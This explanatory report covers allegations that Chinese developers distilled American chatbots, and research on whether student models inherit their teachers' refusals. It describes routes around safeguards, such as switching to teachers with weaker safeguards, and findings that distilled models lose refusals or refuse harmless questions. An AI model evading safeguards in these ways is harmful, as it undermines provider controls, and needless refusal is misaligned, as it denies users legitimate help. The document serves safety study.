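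Repeated copying raises a related worry called model collapse, in which models trained on their own output over several generations write with less variety, losing rare facts and styles first. Lambert considers this concern outdated because developers avoid collapse by mixing in human data, using several teacher models and filtering the results. But those filters usually aim to preserve quality on ordinary tasks. Careful responses to unusual dangerous requests are rare in most training data, and a developer who never tests for them wouldn't notice if the model lost them.

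A model trained on a student's outputs may also pick up habits that the original chatbot never had. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer directly on topics that may be censored. It did not say that Kimi's data had made this necessary, but a developer that trains on a Chinese model's outputs has an obvious reason to check for inherited censorship.

The borrowed feedback may then reach other developers' models. Thinking Machines recommends Inkling-Small, a cheaper model trained with a similar recipe, for grading other models' answers and generating synthetic training data for them. A university that did this could accurately record its teacher model as an American open-weight model. But it would also need training records from Thinking Machines, Moonshot and perhaps Anthropic to find out whose human feedback it had borrowed.

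## Who does it in China, and how strong the evidence is

The best evidence comes from papers in which Chinese researchers describe training models on American chatbots' outputs, but most of it concerns small projects. American companies allege far larger efforts, including some used to train China's best-known models, but outsiders can check little of these claims. The weakest evidence is that some Chinese models produce text identifying them as Claude or ChatGPT, which can happen for several other reasons.

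### What Chinese researchers have published

The widest survey is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

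Alibaba researchers described a more systematic method in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams. None of the three institutions answered Reuters' requests for comment.

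Researchers have little reason to falsely claim that they used a competitor's model, so these accounts are probably accurate. But 10,750 examples is about a fifth the size of Alpaca's dataset, and a paper by Alibaba's researchers doesn't show that the company used the same data in its main products. Reuters did find signs of wider use, including Chinese companies that build software to automate the process and specialist workers who prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a team can pay for one expensive answer and then reuse it for training.

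Reuters had published a smaller review of more than 80 papers and patents in July 2026, drawing on work by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small specialised models that run on local computers. A team building a defence system chooses its prompts for that purpose and has no reason to collect examples of a chatbot refusing to help.

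### What the American companies allege

The accusations began with DeepSeek. According to the law and policy site Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

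In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, which sought reasoning, grades for other answers and rewritten replies to politically sensitive questions. It attributed more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, aimed at reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools, and more than 13 million to MiniMax, aimed at coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed reported the charges.

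Anthropic next accused Alibaba. In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee, it attributed about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people linked to the company, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Alibaba did not reply to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

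By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies, including SenseTime. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them over periods of different lengths, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
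| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would count some activity twice. DeepSeek's use had grown so much that, at its July rate, it would have reached its February total in a little over four hours.

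These counts are of exchanges, not training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers its replies. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may have served only to answer the customer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean data it had already collected.

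Anthropic can see its own traffic, and says it linked the accounts to particular companies with high confidence. A provider usually can't see what a customer does with the answers, but Anthropic could sometimes see more because the accused companies also used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs, which is hard to explain as ordinary use if Anthropic has identified the company correctly.

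But the records are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It has also long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. Many commentators were unsympathetic in February. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement has no bearing on whether Anthropic's figures are right.

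Three US security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.AI abroad), but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The accusations therefore no longer concern only Anthropic's models, although the agencies presumably got some of their evidence from the American companies.

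### What the two governments say

In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to a PC Gamer headline.

The US government has threatened more action than it has taken. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. The administration did not go ahead, according to the legal site Lawfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that Chinese companies could face the blacklist and financial sanctions. In November, the government said it would again tighten its restrictions on chip sales to China.

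On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called US allegations about distillation groundless, described it as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments.

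The ministry also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). At least one company, Thinking Machines, did train its model Inkling partly on Kimi's outputs. But Moonshot released Kimi for others to download and use, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and its terms forbid training rival models on it. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to doing it covertly and on a large scale.

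The US agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The government documents in the Reuters review encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, especially for manufacturers, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

### How much of this was human feedback

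Most of the exchanges concerned coding, tool use and reasoning. Companies can train these skills with automatic rewards, so a student model that copies them may pick up little human judgement. It would probably pick up some, because people's preferences may have shaped how a coding assistant behaves, such as whether it asks before deleting files and whether it admits that a test still fails.

DeepSeek's grading tasks are much closer to borrowing human feedback because, according to Anthropic, they used Claude as a reward model. Interconnects considers it very unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a live grader during reinforcement learning, because the requests came from so many separate accounts. It also dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude as too few to matter, "only scratching the surface" of an experiment. That is a reasonable judgement about DeepSeek's capabilities, but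 preference data comes in much smaller quantities. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Anthropic did not say how many of DeepSeek's exchanges were grading tasks, but if a third were, DeepSeek obtained 50,000 verdicts, which might be enough to train a usable reward model of its own.

Other developers have since used Claude as a judge too. Anthropic says that Zhipu used it to judge models' outputs and to score and filter training data, and that Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of certain answers.

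DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, the people who trained Claude to follow instructions and write tactfully were indirectly helping to teach those models a policy that DeepSeek had chosen. A customer who controls the prompts can use one model's helpfulness to train another model to have values that the first model's developer never intended.

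The customos' questions that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on to Claude could improve coverage, because real users ask about more things than a researcher would think to include. Some of these questions also call for judgement. One user, whom Anthropic believes to have links to the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked through surveillance cameras was behaving abnormally. A student model trained on such an exchange would learn to help or decline as Claude did. However, DeepSeek mostly selected requests from users of coding tools, which would narrow the range of questions.

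Developers may also avoid refusals on purpose by choosing teacher models with weaker safeguards, which leaves few refusals in the training data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers to cybersecurity problems from Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to models whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker.

### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

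Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT when asked who they are. Lambert attributes the Claude cases to supervised fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, in which the model learns which words often occur together in Claude's text.

Suppose a million training examples include 100 in which someone asks the chatbot's name and it replies "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic". Those 100 have almost no effect on the average penalty. But they may be the only examples of that question, and they all give the same answer, so the student can learn it thoroughly. Lambert thinks the name comes mostly with the teacher's reasoning text, and that data without the reasoning would probably not lead the student to call itself Claude. But an ordinary reply can also contain the name.

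A model might instead call itself ChatGPT because the name appeared in its web training data. People have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a base model trained on recent web pages will have been trained on many of them. When it continues a conversation in which somebody asks an AI what it is, "ChatGPT" is therefore a likely next word. A developer might also have fine-tuned the model on a public dataset of chatbot answers without querying the provider's chatbot.

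Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have secretly forwarded some customers' questions to Claude, in which case the answer "I'm Claude" would have been true. A test on downloaded parameters rules this out, but a test through the company's own service doesn't.

A model's claim to be Claude is stronger evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs if models that weren't trained on them rarely make the same claim. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the suspected models were trained on Claude's outputs, and that 40% of those call themselves Claude. If only 10% of the others do, a model that claims to be Claude has an 80% chance of having been trained on its outputs. If 30% of the others do, the chance is only 57%. This suggests that claiming to be Claude is better evidence than claiming to be ChatGPT, since ChatGPT's name is probably much more common on the web.

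When the developer has released the base model, asking it the same question is a more direct check. If it already calls itself ChatGPT, the later fine-tuning need not have caused the mistake. A correct answer from the fine-tuned model proves very little, because a developer can easily delete every example that contains the word "Claude" or add a few hundred with the right name. Even a model that learned its name from Claude's outputs may have learned nothing from them about when to refuse.

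### The case of ByteDance

The evidence is less clear for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023. But The Verge reported in December 2023 that ByteDance had used OpenAI's technology to develop its own language model.

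Both reports could be true. The ban may have come after the work that The Verge described, some employees may have ignored it, or it may have covered training on a rival's answers but allowed other uses, such as testing. ByteDance's early models may therefore have learned something from OpenAI's even if the company later stopped.

Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have named ByteDance, which suggests that the ban held in later years. The agencies' omission is stronger evidence than Anthropic's, because Anthropic would not have seen any use of GPT or Gemini.

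According to Stan, Zhang accepted that the ban would slow progress, and several smaller companies that Anthropic accused have since overtaken ByteDance. This is weak evidence for the value of distillation, because it involves one company that differs from its rivals in many other ways. The research group Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performed poorly for the amount of computing used to train it. It says the same of Grok 3 and Grok 4, yet Musk has testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, so poor efficiency is evidently not a sign that a company has avoided distillation.

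### Did distillation close the gap?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In their September advisory, the agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

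Lambert also doubts that training on chatbot outputs was decisive in the Chinese companies' results, although the amount of text collected could noticeably improve a model. In February, Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had about 20 billion.

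The estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, the same 16.4 million exchanges would contain only about 16 billion tokens. But by Anthropic's later figures, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 151 billion tokens even at that length, so the amount of data is no longer a good reason to doubt that distillation mattered.

Lambert's better argument is that reinforcement learning plays a growing role, and a developer still has to do it for itself. Lambert also thinks Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to have learned much from it.

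In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves, but admits that its evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Savings can be much larger on a single mathematics test, and small student models benefit less. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%. A student model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

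Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably lets a company get several times more out of its computing, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings. A threefold saving covers 1.6 of them, or nearly half, and a fivefold saving would cover about 70%. This is compatible with both sides of the dispute, since distillation could be the largest single reason the gap narrowed and still fall well short of closing it.

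The accused companies' next models may provide a better test. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If distillation is as important as Washington says, those next models should fall further behind. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last. The test will be imperfect, because developers can still use the data they have saved or train on other models' outputs.

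This whole dispute is about where the models' capabilities came from, and their human feedback could have come from a different source. InstructGPT showed that a small amount of feedback can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A Chinese developer could therefore have produced most of its model's skill through its own reinforcement learning and still have taken much of the model's manner from Claude.

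## What a student learns from answers alone: manner, knowledge and refusals

A model can get its manner from one source and its skill from another because it learns the two at very different rates by imitation. Gudibande and colleagues showed this in the first careful test of models trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also found an early sign that a student can pick up some of its teacher's restraint. Later experiments on refusals seem to contradict one another, largely because some start from a base model and others from an already aligned model.

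### Manner without knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues took most of their data from ChatGPT outputs that others had already generated. They used about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They fine-tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

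About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Ties count in the student's favour, so even a perfect copy of ChatGPT would score above 50%, and it would score 70% if raters called 40% of pairs ties. The raters therefore saw the two models as roughly equal.

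The fully trained student nearly matched ChatGPT in manner. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT used a list again 83% of the time when asked the same question a second time. GPT-4 judged that 57% of LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of both the student's and ChatGPT's. The student reached that level after training on 20 million tokens.

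Training on ChatGPT's outputs did not improve the student's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the student model, LLaMA, answered 20% of questions correctly before the training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT answered 31%. It did not improve on coding, mathematics or exam questions either, however much imitation data it received. When asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another, it wrote an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary, much as ChatGPT did, but got the content completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors. The researchers had left coding prompts out of the human evaluation because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers.

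Part of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to the format of the student's answers. The test accepts only an exact match with a short answer, and the student had learned to answer conversationally. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected that the conversational training data conflicted with the tests.

Narrower imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the same LLaMA model from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. A student can learn a specific behaviour from a few thousand focused examples, so copying refusals may also work if refusing is a specific behaviour in this sense.

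### What stronger base models have changed

The students' scores rose steadily with the size of the base model but hardly at all with more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a student's abilities come mostly from its original training, and that fine-tuning teaches it to draw on knowledge it already has. They advised developers to build better base models. They also concluded that if two groups have equally good base models, either can easily copy the persona and behaviour of the other's model.

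Developers can now start from far better base models and have far more data on particular skills. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher, R1, on competition mathematics. This does not refute the 2023 result, because the training concentrated on reasoning and the student started from a strong Qwen model. But it does mean that a student can now learn content as well as style from a teacher's answers.

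The warning about human raters still applies, and it matters more for safety than for knowledge. An expert might spot a wrong fact in an ordinary answer, but nobody can spot a missing refusal unless they test the model with a request it should refuse. Missing refusals are also more serious when the base model is stronger. In 2023, a student that had learned only ChatGPT's manner might have answered a request for a poison with confident nonsense, whereas a student with a strong base model is more likely to answer it correctly.

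### Toxicity, and a first sign of inheritance

Gudibande and colleagues also tested their students on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead language models into offensive text, and scored the output with an automated classifier. Students trained on more imitation data wrote less toxic text, and the researchers say these models learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. The researchers concluded that students inherit the teacher's safety and toxicity "style".

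LLaMA was a base model, so the student learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies rather than keeping a habit LLaMA already had. The researchers did not have to collect refusals deliberately. Users had sent ChatGPT plenty of questionable requests, and some of its replies to them were in the public conversations that became the training data.

The test is weak evidence about refusals, though. The classifier detects offensive language, and any model that learns to sound like a polite assistant will produce less of it. A LLaMA model trained on courteous answers written by people might have improved as much, but the researchers did not train one for comparison. They also did not report how often their model complied with harmful requests. Zephyr wrote a scam message and added a polite disclaimer below it, which shows that a model can be courteous without refusing.

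### How harmless training erodes refusals

Most of the later experiments begin with a student that already refuses harmful requests, so they measure whether it keeps refusing after training. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small aligned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to resemble larger aligned models from the same family. The prompts were harmless instructions that Databricks employees wrote for Dolly. The training loss gave equal weight to reproducing the employees' answers and matching the larger model's token probabilities. This combination of ordinary fine-tuning and logit distillation gave the students more information than a commercial chatbot's customer would have.

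Budathoki and colleagues also trained two versions of each student on the same text, one with the special markers that chatbot training normally uses to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and one without them. They tested every version in the chat format, since that is how people use such models. They also trained some students on the employees' answers alone, with no teacher. The table gives harmful compliance rates on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests.

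| Student | Before training | Human answers only, chat format | Distillation, chat format | Distillation, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 53% | 51% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 29% | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 42% | 41% | 35% |

In the chat format, training on human-written answers did about as much damage as distillation, so the teacher cannot be the main cause. A likelier cause is that every Dolly instruction is harmless and every example shows an assistant complying. Such data does nothing to maintain the student's habit of refusing, however safe the teacher is.

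Llama's results on HarmBench, a second collection of harmful requests, are an exception. Its harmful compliance rate rose from 12% to 22.5% with human answers alone and to 40% with distillation, which suggests that the teacher increased the rate further. But these results were erratic, since the rate stayed between 11% and 13% when the teacher was given text with markers and the student was given text without them, or the reverse.

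To see what had changed inside the students, the researchers averaged each model's internal activity over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, then took the difference. The result is a direction along which the model separates the two kinds of prompt. In Gemma, distillation in the chat format turned this direction well away from the original (a cosine similarity of 0.53, where 1 means no change) and halved the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. Distillation without the chat markers left both almost unchanged. The chat-trained student had therefore lost some of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as its habit of declining some requests.

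Leaving out the markers is simple, but some of its benefit comes from teaching the student less. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to only 23.6 without the markers, compared with 30.2 with them. Budathoki and colleagues argue that weaker learning cannot be the whole explanation, because compliance and usefulness did not always rise together. Part of the harm also moved to a format that the main test did not use. Given requests without markers, the Gemma student trained without them complied with 41%, up from 20% before training.

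Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, likewise found that training on harmless medical answers made a student model less safe. However, their teacher model was weakly aligned and gave unsafe replies to 66% of the test prompts.

### Training on the teacher's refusals

The obvious remedy is to send the teacher harmful requests and train the student on its replies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent it about 28,000 prompts on unsafe subjects in ten languages, then fine-tuned three aligned students on its written answers alone. GPT-4o judged the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages absent from the training data. The teacher itself complied with 3.1% of these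 prompts.

| Student | Before training | After all of o1-mini's answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three models complied with harmful requests more often after training on the full set. Llama's increase was well within chance, but repeated runs confirmed the other two. Gemma did nearly as badly when all its parameters were trained instead of the usual small set of added ones. Larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, though the Qwen model of that size barely changed.

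The content of o1-mini's replies probably explains this. A judging model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which are safe but close to something harmful. Some of the boundary cases discussed a controversial piece of history, steered a risky role-play in a safer direction, or worked through a multiple-choice question about safe and unsafe behaviour. The teacher may have handled each of these well, but a student that hasn't learned why some dangerous-sounding prompts deserve an answer and others don't may just learn to engage with such prompts.

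Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by training the students on the simple refusals alone. The last column shows the results. The students also trained less because the dataset was smaller, which might account for some of Gemma's improvement. Less training cannot explain why Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, so those two must have learned something useful from the refusals.

A developer who copies only blunt refusals gives up much of what the teacher's owner paid for, including the skill of helping with the legitimate part of a borderline request and declining the rest. A student trained on nothing but refusals may also turn down harmless questions, yet it would still score well on a test made up of harmful prompts. Both versions of the training also lowered the students' scores on school mathematics problems by roughly four to nine percentage points.

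These students had little safety to gain from o1-mini. Gemma complied with 5% of the harmful prompts before training and o1-mini with 3.1%, so even perfect imitation would have lowered Gemma's rate by only about two percentage points. A base model has much more room to improve, so the same refusals could help it far more.

### Toxicity, stereotyping and privacy

Broader kinds of good behaviour do not all improve or worsen together. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary aligned models with reasoning models of similar size, including some "distilled" models trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The table gives their averages for the aligned and distilled models.

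| Measure (lower is better) | Aligned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions encouraging bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Private details revealed, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private details revealed, after examples of disclosure | 96.5% | 49.7% |

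A single score for "alignment" would hide how differently the measures changed. Toxicity hardly changed, stereotyping got clearly worse and privacy got clearly better. The harmful compliance rate on a set of adversarial prompts rose from 20% to 80%. The distilled models also became overcautious in places, refusing 32% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong. The aligned models almost never refused these questions.

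DeepSeek did not make its distilled models from the aligned models in the table, so the table is not a before-and-after comparison. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) lists the models DeepSeek started from. Kini and colleagues compare the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters to Alibaba's aligned Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it was built from a separate Qwen model specialised in mathematics and never had the aligned model's safeguards to lose. Comparing it with that mathematics model would be a clean test of whether a student inherits safeguards from its teacher. To test whether an aligned model keeps its own safeguards, researchers would need to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same data.

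The averages show that a model can learn a teacher's reasoning and still have a different mix of good and bad habits from a model aligned by another company, but they don't show which of the student's habits came from the teacher.

### When the student also sees the reasoning

In their own experiments, Pathmanathan and Huang trained students on the reasoning behind safe answers as well as the answers. This method, deliberative alignment, comes from OpenAI. A teacher model receives a prompt with the relevant part of a written safety policy. For a question about hacking, the policy might allow a history of famous hackers but forbid instructions. The teacher reasons about which rule applies and then answers. The developer filters out unsafe results, deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the student on the reasoning and the answer, so the student has to learn the policy from examples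 of its use.

Pathmanathan and Huang paired seven open-weight teachers with six students, all of them already aligned. They measured how often the students complied with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and they report the rate before training for five of the students. Compliance fell in 29 of the 35 pairings that included those five. Some of the drops were large, such as Qwen2.5-14B's, from 29.7% to 4.4% after it learned from a model with 8 billion parameters.

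With QwQ-32B as the teacher, the same student's rate rose to 44.4%. Five of the six students had a higher rate with QwQ-32B than with any other teacher. The OpenThoughts group chose this model for teaching mathematics, but it was a poor teacher of refusals here.

A teacher's size was also a poor predictor of how safe its student became. Qwen2.5-14B became about as safe with a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters as with one of 14 billion, but the smaller teacher seriously harmed the student's other abilities. The student solved 44% of school mathematics problems after learning from the smaller teacher and 84% after learning from the larger one.

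Llama 3.2 1B, the safest student, gained the least. It started with the lowest rates of harmful answers on two other tests, which wrap harmful requests in misleading instructions or stories, and six of its seven teachers made it worse on both. The weakest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, improved on every test with every teacher. This pattern makes sense if the same data can both add refusals and disturb existing ones, because a student with few refusals would then gain overall, while one with many might not.

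The new behaviour was also unreliable. When Pathmanathan and Huang had a student answer the same harmful request eight times, it often gave mostly safe replies even though it had failed on the first try. The student's internal activity was closer to the original model's for unsafe replies than for safe ones, which suggests that the old behaviour was still there under the new reasoning. They used this difference to pick the safest of several replies, which cut failures by roughly a third.

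Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about borrowed feedback. Much of the safety came from the written policy and the filter, not from what the teachers would have done unprompted. The filter, a model called Llama Guard, also judged the results, so the students may partly have learned what it lets through. A developer could not easily repeat the experiment with GPT or Claude, because their owners hide the full reasoning. The developer could still put a policy in the prompt and ask the chatbot to justify its answer, but a justification written for the reader may leave out much of the reasoning.

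### Gaining refusals and keeping them

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that base models can learn refusals from other models' answers, though the experiment was designed to study something else. To get ordinary safe models for comparison, the researchers trained three base models, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion, on 200,000 chatbot conversations and two collections of harmful requests and safe replies. They cite one of these collections, WildJailbreak, as an example of distilling refusals from aligned models. The trained models complied with 0.5% to 2.6% of harmful requests, averaged over four tests.

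Zephyr, the less cautious model, had learned from the same kind of conversations but without the safety collections. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different models and tests, but it suggests that a base model can learn to refuse from answers alone when the prompts include harmful requests.

Models can lose these refusals in later training. Shang and colleagues next fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and compliance rose to 14% for SmolLM2 and to 17% and 19% for the two Llama models. A start-up could therefore copy a chatbot's refusals and then lose many of them when it next improved its product.

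The researchers tested whether a different teacher could make the refusals last. They used SafeLM, whose developers had built safety into its original training. The developers started with SmolLM2's training text, reworded moderately unsafe web pages to add context, and turned the worst ones into dialogues with refusals or articles explaining the harm. SafeLM keeps its refusals well but performs poorly at most other tasks. The table shows average harmful compliance before and after the mathematics training. All the models were also trained on the conversations and safety collections.

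| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2, taught on text that SafeLM wrote | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, taught by an ordinary safe model | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, taught by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |

One student learned from text that SafeLM wrote, and even had SafeLM's probabilities for every token of it. SafeLM taught the other student on-policy. Before the mathematics training, the two looked almost exactly as safe as each other, so a safety test at release would not have distinguished them. Afterwards, the first student's harmful compliance rate was three times as high as the second's.

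On-policy distillation probably worked better because SafeLM could correct harmful answers that the student itself had begun. After this training, the student was much less likely to use harmful words at the points where the original SmolLM2 had used them. It learned this caution without losing its general abilities, averaging 48% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with SafeLM's 27%.

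The benefit was smaller for students from another model family. After the mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 12% of harmful requests if SafeLM had been its teacher and 17% if not. Deliberately adding harmful examples to the later training could also remove the protection. Once they made up a fifth of the examples, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than one that had never had a safety-pretrained teacher. SafeLM was the only such teacher tested, so the results may depend on something particular to it.

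Commercial interfaces rule out on-policy distillation, so the start-up that buys answers is closest to the third row of the table. Its student model's refusals look sound at first but gradually disappear with further training.

### Whether answers can carry the reasons

Refusals might last longer, and extend to more situations, if the student learned why the teacher refuses. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) tested a related idea on older Claude models. When a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate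 audits.

A dataset of copied refusals closely resembles the last of these. It shows the right behaviour in the situations somebody thought to include, and Kutasov and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect that a student trained on it will score well on similar requests but gain little on others.

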